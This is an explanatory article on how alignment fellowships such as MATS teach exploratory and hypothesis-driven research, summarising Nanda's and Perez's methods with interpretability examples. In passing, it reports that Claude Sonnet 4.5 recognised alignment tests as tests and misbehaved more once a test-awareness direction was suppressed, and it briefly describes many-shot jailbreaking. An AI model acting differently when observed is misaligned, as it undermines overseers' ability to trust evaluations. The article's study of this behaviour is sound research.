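# How alignment mentorship programs such as MATS teach exploratory and hypothesis-driven research

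## The programs and the two styles of research

AI alignment mentorship programs are short research fellowships that pair people new to the field with an experienced researcher as a mentor for a project of a few months. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to notice when they do not. Fellows learn it mostly by doing the project. Much of what mentors teach is how long to explore without a definite claim in mind, when to settle on a claim and test it, and how to find out within days that an idea will fail. One worry is that, because the programs are short and usually end with something to show, they steer people toward quick projects that demonstrate well.

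### MATS, SPAR and the lab fellowships

MATS, an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London, is the best known of these programs. Its name once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but its *Frequently asked questions* now gives Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. Its main program is a full-time fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks. Anyone aged 18 or over may apply, from any country and without earlier experience in AI safety. In January 2026, MATS told applicants that about half its fellows are international and that many successful fellows have come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. Selection is fairly demanding, with reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews that vary by mentor.

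The mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. One or more mentors run each "stream", which has its own research agenda and fellows. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with plans and obstacles.

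MATS has grown quickly. It announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, its largest cohort up to then. In January 2026 MATS said it had supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, and by August it put the number at over 630. These researchers have produced more than 220 research papers, according to the MATS website. Fellows in the empirical track run machine-learning experiments, and the program has separate tracks for theory, forecasting, governance, security, biosecurity and founding new organizations.

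Streams differ in who picks the project. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, mentors assign the direction and fellows choose how to pursue it. In a stream on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical theory of agents, mentor and fellow discuss possible topics and aim to settle on one by the second week. The stream led by Anthropic researchers opens with mentors pitching projects, and fellows then have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences.

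SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. Participants spend 5 to 20 hours a week on a three-month project and need no research experience. According to Kairos, which runs SPAR, the program offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, up from 80 the previous fall, when it had 309 participants in 55 countries.

AI companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Each spends four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers propose and the fellows help shape. OpenAI's pilot fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and OpenAI expects fellows to produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end (OpenAI, 2026).

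### Exploratory and hypothesis-driven research

Exploratory research is done to learn what is there and which questions are worth asking, before anyone has a definite claim to test. Hypothesis-driven research starts with a claim and runs experiments that could support or contradict it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, illustrates both with questions about chat models in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). Exploration might start with "What changes in a language model during chat training?", while a hypothesis-driven project could test whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the end-of-turn token.

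Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a "base" model that continues any passage it is given. Further training on conversations turns it into a chat model, which answers questions and declines some requests. Both models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Conversations also contain template tokens, which mark where the user's message starts and ends and where the reply should begin. The end-of-turn token marks the end of a message.

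Researchers who ask what chat training changes in a model start without a specific place to look. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), a MATS project that Nanda supervised, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. At every token, a model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. The researchers used a crosscoder, which breaks the activations of both models into one shared dictionary of recurring components, called latents. Each latent has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. Comparing the lengths of the two directions gives a score from 0 to 1. A latent that scores above 0.9 has almost no presence in the base model, so chat training may have added it.

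The standard way of training a crosscoder turned out to be faulty, because its penalty on the length of the directions made many concepts that exist in both models look exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues switched to a variant without that penalty before they concluded much from their results. Exploratory research needs this kind of checking even when it isn't testing a claim, because otherwise the researcher can mistake artifacts of the tool for properties of the model.

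The researchers used the better crosscoder to see which texts activated the chat-only latents. One latent responded to questions about personal experience, and far more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Another became active when the user stated something false. Several corresponded to different reasons for refusing a request. 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens. Researchers can use that figure to decide where to look next, even if they hadn't predicted it.

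It also suggests that much of what makes a chat model behave like one is located at the template tokens. To test this, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid from the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. They ran this mixture through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the hybrid's predictions with the real chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 over nine tokens near the start, where base and chat models differ most.

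For comparison, an earlier experiment added the more chat-specific half of a set of latents to the base model's activations at every token, which closed about half of the gap between the models over the same early tokens. Intervening only at the template tokens closed as much of the gap or slightly more. If it had closed almost none, that would have been evidence against the claim. Because part of the gap remained, the result supported a weaker version of the claim.

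This does not yet establish the hypothesis about a stored summary. The template tokens include markers other than end-of-turn, and a marker could matter only because it switches the model into answering mode, whatever the user asked. A direct test would take two prompts that differ in one fact, run the model on the first, and replace its activations at the end-of-turn token with those from the second. If the reply then follows the second prompt, the token was carrying information about what the user wrote, but if the reply does not change, the model probably gets that information directly from the user's words.

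*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports an older experiment of this form, on punctuation. Tigges and colleagues gave a model short stories about people's likes and dislikes, then swapped in activations from versions with the feeling reversed ("John loves parties" for "John hates parties"). They measured the logit difference, the margin by which the model prefers one continuation over another. Swapping the phrases together with their commas reduced the margin by 75%. Swapping only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%. The commas, which have no sentiment of their own, therefore carried about as much of the relevant information as the words before them. This makes it plausible that the end-of-turn token holds a summary, but does not establish it. Even a successful swap of a single fact would not show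 whether the token holds a summary or just that fact.

The same technique can be used in both styles of research. For example, a researcher can explore by swapping activations at every position in a prompt to see which swaps have an effect, or test a hypothesis by writing down the expected result of a swap at one specified token before running it.

### Terms used in the advice

De-risking means testing early, and with as little work as possible, the part of a project most likely to make it fail. For the end-of-turn hypothesis, the risk is that swapping activations there changes nothing. A fellow can try the swap by hand on a dozen prompts before building a dataset of thousands.

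The feedback loop is the time from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result. A swap on a small model takes minutes, whereas an idea that requires training a new crosscoder takes far longer to check. The length of this loop determines how many wrong ideas a fellow has time to test in a twelve-week program.

Research taste is judgment about which questions, experiments and anomalies are worth pursuing, and when to stop. Nanda uses the term to include noticing which odd results deserve attention, designing experiments that separate rival explanations, and deciding which findings belong at the center of a write-up. People often use it more narrowly, to mean only the choice of a problem. Running a separate experiment to follow up the 40% figure was a small example of research taste.

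A legible output is work that an outsider can see and assess, such as a paper, a post, a poster or a codebase. According to SPAR's *Mentor* listing from 2025, midterm and final reports are compulsory because legible outputs are important for both mentors and participants. Plenty of good exploration is not legible. For example, a researcher may learn a great deal from trying and abandoning six ideas, but a notebook of those ideas gives a hiring manager little to judge.

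### Three ways a short term could bias research

The worry about short programs is that they push fellows toward research that is quick to finish and easy to present. On this view, a fellow who has three or four months and must present a result at the end would do different research with the same mentor if given much longer. The comparison is less clear for MATS because about three quarters of its fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. For them, the end of the main program is closer to a checkpoint, though one that helps decide whether they can stay.

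A short term could change which projects people take on. MATS has more or less acknowledged that some work does not fit. When it announced a Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers in August 2026, it wrote that foundational problems, such as overseeing systems too capable for people to review, often need years of concentrated effort. That is a reason to offer longer posts, but it is weaker evidence about what fellows in the short program would otherwise have chosen, particularly as mentors do much of the choosing. If there is a bias, it may already be present in the projects that mentors think to pitch. Looking for it therefore requires records of what programs offer and what fellows pick, ideally compared with the choices of similar people who had more time. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) makes a start by collecting the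 projects and streams that MATS, SPAR and two other programs list publicly and sorting them by theme. Such a catalog can show where the offers cluster, but not how far the length of the programs is responsible, since mentors would presumably favor some of the same topics anyway.

A fellow with a well-chosen project may still stop exploring too soon. With the symposium a month away, someone who has noticed the activity on template tokens might settle on the first hypothesis that fits and leave the stranger latents unexamined. Finished papers are poor evidence of this because they seldom record the order of events or what the researchers dropped. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, but that figure doesn't show whether they committed to a hypothesis too early. Dated accounts of individual projects are more useful, as is formal reasoning about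 the value of another week of exploration. Stopping early isn't necessarily a mistake, since some people would otherwise explore indefinitely, and a deadline may bring their decision closer to the right time.

Finally, a fellow may present results misleadingly even when the project and the timing were sound, for example by writing up a pattern found while browsing as though it had been a prediction, or by leaving out a baseline that did nearly as well. Nanda warns that researchers who think about a conference paper from the outset can drift toward questions that look good and evidence that reviewers will like. He bases this on his experience supervising papers, not on a count of how often the drift occurs. To detect it, someone would have to compare papers with the experiment logs behind them, or rerun the experiments. In at least one MATS paper, Minder and colleagues show how much the template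 tokens explain but add that this is "not the complete picture".

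## Advice on exploring first and testing hypotheses later

Nanda has written more fully than any other MATS mentor about how to get from open-ended exploration to a tested claim. He had supervised more than 20 papers when he started a sequence of four posts in April 2025 with *How I Think About My Research Process*, and he added a long guide for beginners in September. His field, mechanistic interpretability, studies models through their weights and activations, but he hopes the advice will also apply to other experimental work with short feedback loops. He presents the advice as his own opinion and doesn't compare fellows who followed it with fellows who didn't.

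### The four stages

Nanda splits a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Exploration is exploratory research in the sense used above, and understanding is hypothesis-driven research.

Ideation, or choosing a problem, can take a long search, or almost no time if a mentor supplies one. For a first project or two, Nanda suggests taking the mentor's idea, or replicating a published result and extending it, after reading only a few key papers. Someone who wants to practice can spend an hour writing down at least 20 ideas, rate each out of ten in private, and then ask a mentor to rate the same list. Large gaps between the two ratings are worth discussing. The usual mistake is to hold out for the best possible project. Nanda's only test for leaving this stage is knowing roughly what others have already found. He announced a separate post on choosing problems, but the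 fourth post in *How I Think About My Research Process* is about writing papers instead.

The goal of exploration is to gain information. The researcher reads outputs, varies prompts, plots the same data in several ways and runs small interventions. Nanda finds that people often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what the plan should be. Much of that time goes into finding the right question. For example, once someone has noticed that it matters where a model stores information, turning that into a precise hypothesis is often easy. People go wrong by getting stuck because they have no plan, following one anomaly for days, or getting attached to an early idea. Exploration ends when the researcher can write down a specific hypothesis and describe evidence that would show whether it is true.

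The understanding stage is closer to what most people imagine research to be. Researchers try to convince themselves, one way or the other, about a key hypothesis. A good experiment gives clearly different results depending on which of several plausible explanations is true. To design one, Nanda imagines that the hypothesis is true, works out what else would follow, and looks for a consequence he can check. The common failure is too little skepticism, which he warns feels like ordinary research to the person doing it. Researchers often return to exploration for a while because the hypothesis was badly posed or a result makes no sense. They move on when the evidence has fairly well convinced them.

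In the distillation stage, researchers write up their findings so that other people can check them. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda recommends limiting a paper to one to three claims, since readers rarely remember more. He advises his fellows to start writing a month before a conference deadline, because writing exposes missing experiments and many people only understand their project once they have written it up. In a 12-week program, that leaves about eight weeks for everything else. The typical mistake is to treat the write-up as an afterthought. If writing reveals that things are messier than the researcher believed, it is normal to go back to an earlier stage.

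### Why new researchers get stuck

Junior researchers often stall early in a project because they don't know what to do next. Nanda thinks this happens because they believe they are testing hypotheses when they are still exploring. They feel they should have a clear goal, a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad about having none. But someone who has just asked what chat training changes in a model is unlikely to have a good hypothesis yet, and inventing one to feel productive would narrow the search too soon.

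The diagnosis comes from his experience as a supervisor. A fellow could also run out of next steps because their tools are slow or they don't understand the technique well. His remedies should help in either case, since most of them are ways to find a next step.

A researcher without a theory can still use standard techniques, such as reading the model's replies and any written reasoning, changing the prompt, and reading examples from the dataset. The researcher can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from the model's activations, or try steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and watching how behavior changes. If none of these appeals, Nanda sets a five-minute timer and lists things he is curious about. He cares more about running many experiments than about finding the best one, and suggests aiming for a new plot every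 few minutes when experiments are quick.

He also recommends keeping a highlights document, separate from the full research log, for only the most interesting results, because connections are easier to spot there. A fellow who finds three latents related to refusal on three different days may not notice the connection until they are listed together.

A researcher without a plan still needs to set priorities, and should keep asking whether they are learning enough per unit of time. For short practice projects, Nanda says to change approach after two hours without learning anything, and to consider another problem after two or three dead ends. In longer projects he allows about five hours before changing approach, and two days before seriously considering a change of direction. Before running any experiment that takes more than half an hour, he would ask whether he could learn as much from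 a faster one. If a fellow ran 48 ten-minute experiments in an eight-hour day, and each had a one-in-five chance of teaching them something, they could expect nine or ten useful results, as long as the experiments differed enough from one another. A single day-long experiment would have to be very informative to be worth as much. Nanda refers readers to an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, for more on setting priorities.

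These limits are prompts to reconsider, and they suit some people better than others. Nanda points out that some researchers get stuck on unproductive tangents and need to move on sooner, while others switch so often that they learn nothing from any attempt.

### How the standard of evidence rises

During exploration, a single prompt is enough to act on, and a fellow can spend an afternoon investigating one odd reply. Believing something false for a while does little harm if the fellow keeps running quick, varied experiments that would expose the mistake. Nanda warns against too much doubt at this stage, because researchers have to follow up unproven ideas to find out what those ideas predict.

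When researchers move from exploring to testing a hypothesis, they should measure effects across many cases and choose any case studies at random, because people pick examples that favor their hypothesis without noticing. Claims that something exists are an exception, since one trustworthy example is enough to show that it does.

A result also needs a baseline. In the latent experiment by Minder and colleagues, the half of the latents scored as more chat-specific closed 50% of the early-token gap between the base and chat models, while the other half closed only 6%. Without the second figure, a reader could think that any large set of components from the chat model would have done as well. With the faulty crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, so the score did not show which latents mattered.

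Rival explanations matter because a result supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the first predicts it better. If a fellow's favorite hypothesis gives a result a 90% chance and a duller explanation gives it 80%, the result multiplies the favorite's odds against the duller one by 90/80, or about 1.1. If the duller explanation gives it only a 10% chance, the result multiplies them by 9. Nanda thinks explicit numbers are usually overkill, but he uses the comparison to remind himself to ask about the rival. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that it leaves a simple, boring explanation untested. He guesses that at least half of papers are basically useless for lack of skepticism.

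Nanda is also strict about statistics. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and 0.05 is a common threshold. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* recommends a stricter threshold, and for exploratory work it advises doubting any result that is not below 0.001, because the researcher could have landed on many different hypotheses. Minder and colleagues, for example, compared sets of 3,176 latents. A fellow who tested that many for a link to something irrelevant would expect about 159 to pass by chance at 0.05, and about 3 at 0.001. Nanda cites Gordon and colleagues (2021), who looked at 103 replication attempts in psychology and found that results with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05.

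Publication requires stronger evidence still, because readers are skeptical and saw none of the exploration. Nanda recommends verifying at least three quarters of the experiments worth mentioning, rebuilding the crucial ones in a different way where possible, and keeping track of which results came before the claim and which came after. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation made after seeing the results, though it can still mislead. In a study of small networks, Nanda worked out which algorithm a network should use before seeing the key evidence, and felt very confident about it. Follow-up work showed that the network used a different algorithm involving the same branch of mathematics.

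### The first plausible hypothesis

Nanda tells researchers not to start testing as soon as one hypothesis looks plausible. They should first ask which anomalies it leaves unexplained and what else could produce the same observations. The usual hypothesis-testing framework can mislead here because it relies on researchers being able to list all the candidate hypotheses. He argues that they should normally leave most of the probability on "something I haven't thought of yet".

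Ignoring explanations nobody has thought of yet can make a fellow much too confident in a hypothesis. Suppose a fellow has two hypotheses, A and B, and considers A twice as likely. The fellow then gets a result that A predicts with 90% probability and B with 10%. If A and B are the only possibilities, the probability of A rises from 67% to 95%, and the fellow might seem ready to start writing. Suppose instead that A starts at 20%, B at 10%, and the other 70% belongs to explanations nobody has thought of, which would produce the same result half the time. The probability of A becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.01 + 0.35), or only 33%.

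The "half the time" is a guess, since nobody can say exactly what an unknown explanation predicts, but it suggests looking for results that A predicts and unlisted explanations would rarely produce. If the fellow finds a result that A still predicts with 90% probability, but that unlisted explanations would produce only 5% of the time, A's probability rises to 80%. More exploration helps by turning some unlisted explanations into listed ones and by showing which results would be surprising.

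### Learning the slow skills

Nanda's September 2025 guide turns this advice into a training sequence. Beginners first spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on basics such as coding a small language model and learning the standard techniques. They then spend two to four weeks practicing exploration and understanding on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They can borrow ideas for these projects and needn't write up the results. After that, they work in research sprints of one or two weeks. Each sprint ends with an hour or two of review, after which they switch to another project unless the current one is going really well.

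The order follows how quickly people get feedback on each skill. They find out within minutes or hours whether they have written and debugged an experiment properly. Feedback takes days for exploring without getting stuck or writing up results, weeks for deciding which experiment to run next or when to abandon a direction, and months for coming up with good research ideas. Since people improve by seeing how their decisions turn out, Nanda recommends starting with the skills that get fast feedback and relying on a mentor or a published paper for those that get slow feedback.

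A 12-week program is short by this standard. A fellow who works in sprints decides 6 to 12 times whether to continue, but will probably finish only one or two projects. Learning the basics and doing throwaway projects would take six to eight weeks, so fellows need to have done much of this before they arrive. Nanda's stream has a five-week online phase, ending in a two-week sprint, before its 12 weeks of research.

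Two exercises can give fellows quick feedback on judgments that would otherwise take months to check. Before each meeting, a fellow can write down what the mentor will probably say, then ask about every wrong guess. When reading a paper, the fellow can stop after the introduction and predict the methods and results. The quality of this feedback varies, and Nanda acknowledges that many mentors have poor research taste and that published papers are a biased sample of research.

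### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

During 2025, Nanda's team changed how it chooses problems. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from problems it considers critical to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

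Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which break one model's activations into components much as a crosscoder does for two. The team spent most of 2024 on them, at first trying to rebuild the activations more accurately from a small number of components. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda admits to learning little from this in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it asked what the tool could do. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but simpler methods beat them when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

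Under the new approach, a project needs a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe AGI, and a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, built from a single pair of prompts, the misbehavior rate rose to about 8%. The North Star here is to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behavior in a current model.

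The team still allows exploration within limits. An exploratory project can start from curiosity alone, but it should study a setting likely to matter for future systems, such as models that reason at length. Work on toy models or very small language models needs a stronger justification. After about two weeks, the researcher should look for a proxy task that confirms the insight, and the task can't be defined only in interpretability concepts. If the researcher doesn't find one, the team recommends at most one extension, also of fixed length. It often advises early-stage researchers to set a tentative proxy task at the start, explore for a few days and then revise the task.

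The team gives Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's MATS project as one example, in an account it calls stylized. They compared a base model with one trained to reason and found that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could also do this fairly well when given the "Wait". They therefore guessed that the base model already has such habits but doesn't use them at the right times. They let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They chose this proxy task after forming the hypothesis.

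Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, works with fewer limits. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. In a MATS project he supervised, Christina Lu and colleagues started from the vague question of what "the Assistant" is and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They then found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, which gave them concrete questions to test, such as whether strengthening it makes a model harder to manipulate. A two-week limit might well have ended the project. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team can relax the limits because it has great research taste and early access to new models, and that many readers don't have these advantages. Most fellows have neither, although Lu could draw on Lindsey's taste.

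The team concedes that undirected exploration might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs. It would still encourage the next researcher to be pragmatic, because it expects curiosity-driven work to attract more people than its value justifies. This is the team's impression of the field, and it gives no count to support it. The shift toward pragmatism affects which projects fellows are offered. MATS describes Nanda's stream as starting from the obstacles between the present and where people want to be by the time of AGI, and a project has to be relevant to those obstacles before anyone begins to explore.

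### One hypothesis from start to finish

The end-of-turn hypothesis shows how the stages fit together. Suppose a mentor asks a fellow to study what chat training changes. The fellow first reads what others have found. Minder and colleagues traced much of the difference between base and chat models to template tokens. They cite Leong and colleagues (2025), who found that refusals rely on information the model gathers at those tokens. So some information about the user's request reaches the template tokens, but these findings don't establish how much reaches the end-of-turn token in particular, or whether ordinary answers depend on it.

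The fellow starts exploring with a handful of prompts. One quick experiment is to swap the end-of-turn activations between a question about France and one about Peru, one layer at a time, and read the replies. Suppose the swap changes the answers to short questions but not to long ones. The fellow records both results in the highlights document. The end-of-turn token might summarize short messages, but the same pattern could appear if it held only the last few words, or if other template tokens carried most of the information in long prompts. Before building a dataset, the fellow therefore tries some long prompts with the key fact at the end and others with it at the beginning.

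By now the fellow can state a sharper hypothesis, that the end-of-turn token carries enough information about the message for the model to answer without using the message's own tokens. Language models move information between tokens through attention, in which each token draws information from earlier ones, and researchers can block chosen links. If no token after the end-of-turn token can draw directly on the user's words, anything the reply contains about the message must have come through the end-of-turn token. For comparison, the fellow can make the last word of the message the only route instead, since that word can also draw on everything before it. The explanations then predict different results.

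| Explanation | End-of-turn token is the only route | Last word is the only route |
|---|---|---|
| The end-of-turn token holds a summary | Replies answer the whole message | Replies miss most of the message |
| Any late token gathers a summary | Replies answer the whole message | Replies answer the whole message |
| The end-of-turn token holds only the last few words | Replies answer the end of the message | Replies answer the end of the message at best |
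| The token only marks that it is time to answer | Replies are unrelated to the message | Replies are mostly unrelated to the message |

The fellow writes these predictions down before running the test on several hundred randomly chosen prompts. Blocking links may damage the model because it was never trained with them blocked, so a failure would be weaker evidence than a success. To check for this, the fellow can put an irrelevant paragraph before the question, block the reply from reading only that paragraph, and see whether the answers stay about as good. If the results match no row of the table, the fellow should go back to exploring with a better question.

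Under the pragmatic approach, the fellow would also look for a proxy task, such as detecting harmful requests. They could compare a probe that reads only the end-of-turn token with a probe that reads every token and with a language model that classifies the text directly. If the single-token probe did as well as the other two, that would partly support the hypothesis and could reduce the compute needed for monitoring.

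In the write-up, the fellow should claim only what the evidence supports, for example that in Gemma 2 2B the end-of-turn token alone is enough for most short factual questions but few long ones. The fellow should also include the baselines and randomly chosen replies, and say which predictions came before the results. A finding that the token holds very little is worth publishing too. Nanda rates a well-analyzed negative result above a poorly supported positive one.

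### Aiming at a conference

Nanda wants researchers to take writing seriously, but he thinks many overrate it and aim from the start to get a paper into a conference. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he warns that this can lead them to choose attractive questions and evidence that will please reviewers. In the end-of-turn project, a fellow aiming for a conference might skip the attention test, which could easily give a mixed answer, and instead build a new method for finding "summary tokens" that beats an older method on some benchmark. Nanda also observes that many reviewers undervalue careful replications and negative results, even though both can change what people should believe.

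Nanda prefers to do research for its scientific value and adapt it for peer review at the end. He admits that he is fortunate to be able to do this, and that publication brings career benefits. Fellows feel those incentives more strongly. He advertises his stream to people who want supervision in writing an interpretability paper, and he tells beginners that good public work is their best credential. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* suggests that they choose projects with a fairly obvious story, such as one method beating the best existing method on a given measure. This is sensible advice for someone learning to write a paper, but even before any exploration has started, it favors work that is easy to present.

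## Advice on fast prototyping with language models

Nanda's advice comes from interpretability, where an experiment often takes minutes. Much other alignment research studies how models behave when people prompt or train them, and one experiment can take all night. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who supervises fellows at MATS and at a similar program called Astra, gives advice for this kind of work in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, which he published in February 2024 and has edited since. Some of the models he names, such as GPT-4, and some of his settings are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them.

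Perez builds on Steinhardt's principle that researchers should reduce uncertainty as fast as they can. He thinks people who always test an idea the quickest way available can learn at least ten times as much per hour about what will work. Sometimes the quickest way is to send a single message to a chatbot.

### From a chat prompt to reinforcement learning

Perez lists ways to get a model to do something in the order he would try them, and tells collaborators to skip a step only for a very strong reason. Suppose a fellow is studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. The fellow needs thousands of realistic messages in which a user insists on something false, and hopes a language model can write them.

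The fellow starts in an ordinary chat window, where no code is needed. They send 10 to 100 requests to several models and revise the instructions whenever a reply goes wrong. For example, if all the imaginary users in the replies sound rude, the fellow asks for polite ones. If instructions aren't enough, the fellow adds one to ten ideal messages to the prompt as examples, which takes longer because someone has to write them. The next step is to fill the prompt with as many examples as it will hold. This requires finding or building a labeled dataset, and the model has to process a much longer prompt each time.

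The next step is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N messages and a scorer picks the best. The scorer can be another language model with suitable instructions, or a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Generating the messages costs N times as much, and the fellow also has to check the scorer, because extra samples help only if it can identify the good ones. Perez considers 8 samples acceptable and 100 great. If one message in ten is realistic enough, 8 independent samples will include a good one 57% of the time, and 100 samples almost always will. If only one in a hundred is good enough, the chances are 8% with 8 samples and 63% with 100.

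Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired output. Each run takes longer than sampling, and the fellow may need several runs with different settings to tell whether the idea failed or the settings were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers during training, a scorer rewards them, and highly rewarded answers become more likely. Perez treats reinforcement learning as a last resort because it takes more time and computing power and needs more complicated code. Best-of-N sampling can use the same scorer without any training, so it takes little computing power to see what a highly rewarded answer looks like. If the top-scoring answers are all long and flattering, the fellow can fix the scorer before training anything.

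An early success in this sequence makes the later steps unnecessary, but an early failure is harder to interpret. Training sometimes produces behavior that no prompt does, so a fellow who stops after 50 chat messages may abandon an idea that would have worked with fine-tuning.

### Overnight runs

Perez recommends keeping long experiments under about 16 hours. A run that starts at 6 p.m. then finishes by 10 the next morning, and the fellow has the day to read the results, choose the next experiment and code it. A 24-hour run finishes at the end of the working day, so the fellow can't start the next one until the following evening. Over 12 five-day weeks, a fellow could get up to 60 results from overnight runs but only about 30 from 24-hour ones.

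Perez shortens runs by using a smaller model, shorter prompts, fewer passes through the training data, or 300 to 1,000 test questions instead of a full test set. Using fewer questions makes the results less precise. If a model gets half the answers right, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 300 questions and 3 points with 1,000. With 300 questions, a fellow could easily detect a 20-point improvement, but a 4-point improvement might be chance.

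### How long each phase lasts

Perez divides a project into exploratory, execution and writing phases. In the exploratory phase, for which he sets no length, researchers talk to colleagues about which problems matter, skim papers and test ideas in experiments that take a day or less. The execution phase takes up the vast majority of the project. Writing a paper usually takes two to four weeks or more, and he tells first-time writers to expect the longer end of that range.

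This seems to conflict with Nanda's observation that people often spend more than half of a project exploring. Some of the difference is only in terminology, because Perez's execution phase includes deciding each morning what to run next. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (2025), John Hughes and Perez instead distinguish two ways of working. In "de-risk mode", researchers write quick, disposable code to answer the most important question. For example, the first test of many-shot jailbreaking, which gets around a model's safety training with a very long prompt full of examples, took about 50 lines of code. Once an idea looks promising, researchers switch to "extended project mode" and write code that they test, review and keep. Perez spends about 75% of his time in de-risk mode. Nanda commented that interpretability projects often stay in that mode almost to the end.

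Perez's junior collaborators also have less to explore, because he has usually chosen the direction for them. This may be common at MATS. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026), Boyd Kane estimated that most teams spent zero to two weeks looking at one or two projects before getting to work. His own team spent about five of its 12 weeks exploring, which he considered unusual.

### What Perez looks for in collaborators

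Perez gives rough weights to the qualities he wants in a collaborator.

| Quality | Weight | What doing well looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Discussing an idea one day and reporting the next day whether it worked |
| Getting things to work | 25% | Finding out why something failed and fixing it |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Proposing next steps that the supervisor can simply approve |
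| High-level direction | 10% | Noticing a more important question and testing it without asking |
| Communication | 5% | Sending results that take little time to understand |
| Other | 5% | Being a good teammate, for example |

The top two rows make up the 70% that he gives to getting ideas to work quickly. He gives execution even more weight for someone on a first project, since he often sets the direction himself. He thinks most people can become good or great by these criteria after 6 to 18 months of trying, so a three-month program is only the start of this training. He recalls that he was still bad at implementing ideas quickly about six months into his own research.

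Fellows who work this way get a lot of practice at running experiments and choosing the next one, but much less at deciding what a project should be about. Perez asks them to present a ranked list of next steps with their results, so they get regular feedback on small decisions.

The weights also include no separate item for trying to disprove a result, which matters because Perez encourages people to try many things until one works. Suppose a fellow tries 20 changes that have no effect, and tests each on 300 new questions that the model has a 50% chance of getting right. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to improve the score by about five points. Rerunning that change on fresh questions would expose the mistake, but a fellow trying to impress a mentor with quick successes has little reason to do so unless the mentor asks.

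### Trying an idea before arguing for it

In an interview about how he chooses projects, Perez said he works both top-down, starting with a problem and looking for solutions, and bottom-up, starting with something that seems to work and looking for a problem it might help with. He thinks alignment researchers underrate the bottom-up approach. Many junior researchers spend a month or more reading, find a convincing criticism of every idea, and become discouraged. He would rather they spend an hour on a small training run and work out its importance in parallel.

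Perez gives the example of situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it. He thought of a question that might get an interesting response, tried it on some models, and only then considered what a larger project might look like. He argues that it is hard to judge in the abstract whether such tests are worthwhile, because so much depends on the details. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation and asks for comments, so people have some evidence when they debate whether the project is important. He also writes two-page project plans, and often the most useful comment on these is that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded.

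Perez is wary of projects where each experiment takes more than a day or the first result takes a month of work. He makes exceptions for very good ideas, and suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to turn base models into chat models, may have been one.

Researchers often waste time on projects that keep making some progress but never produce a clear result. Perez finds it easier to leave such a project if he has a specific alternative in mind. He once had a data company write test questions about whether models seek power, and each round took about a week. Over a weekend, he had language models write them instead and got hundreds of tests. This side project now looked so much better than his main one that he switched to it.

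Perez mostly advises junior researchers against running two projects at once, because keeping up with one already takes so much time. He estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes close to nothing on balance. If so, SPAR's part-time participants may learn a lot but add little to their projects. Instead of taking on a second project, he suggests that juniors ask others which directions look promising, and perhaps pause their project for a week to de-risk one of them.

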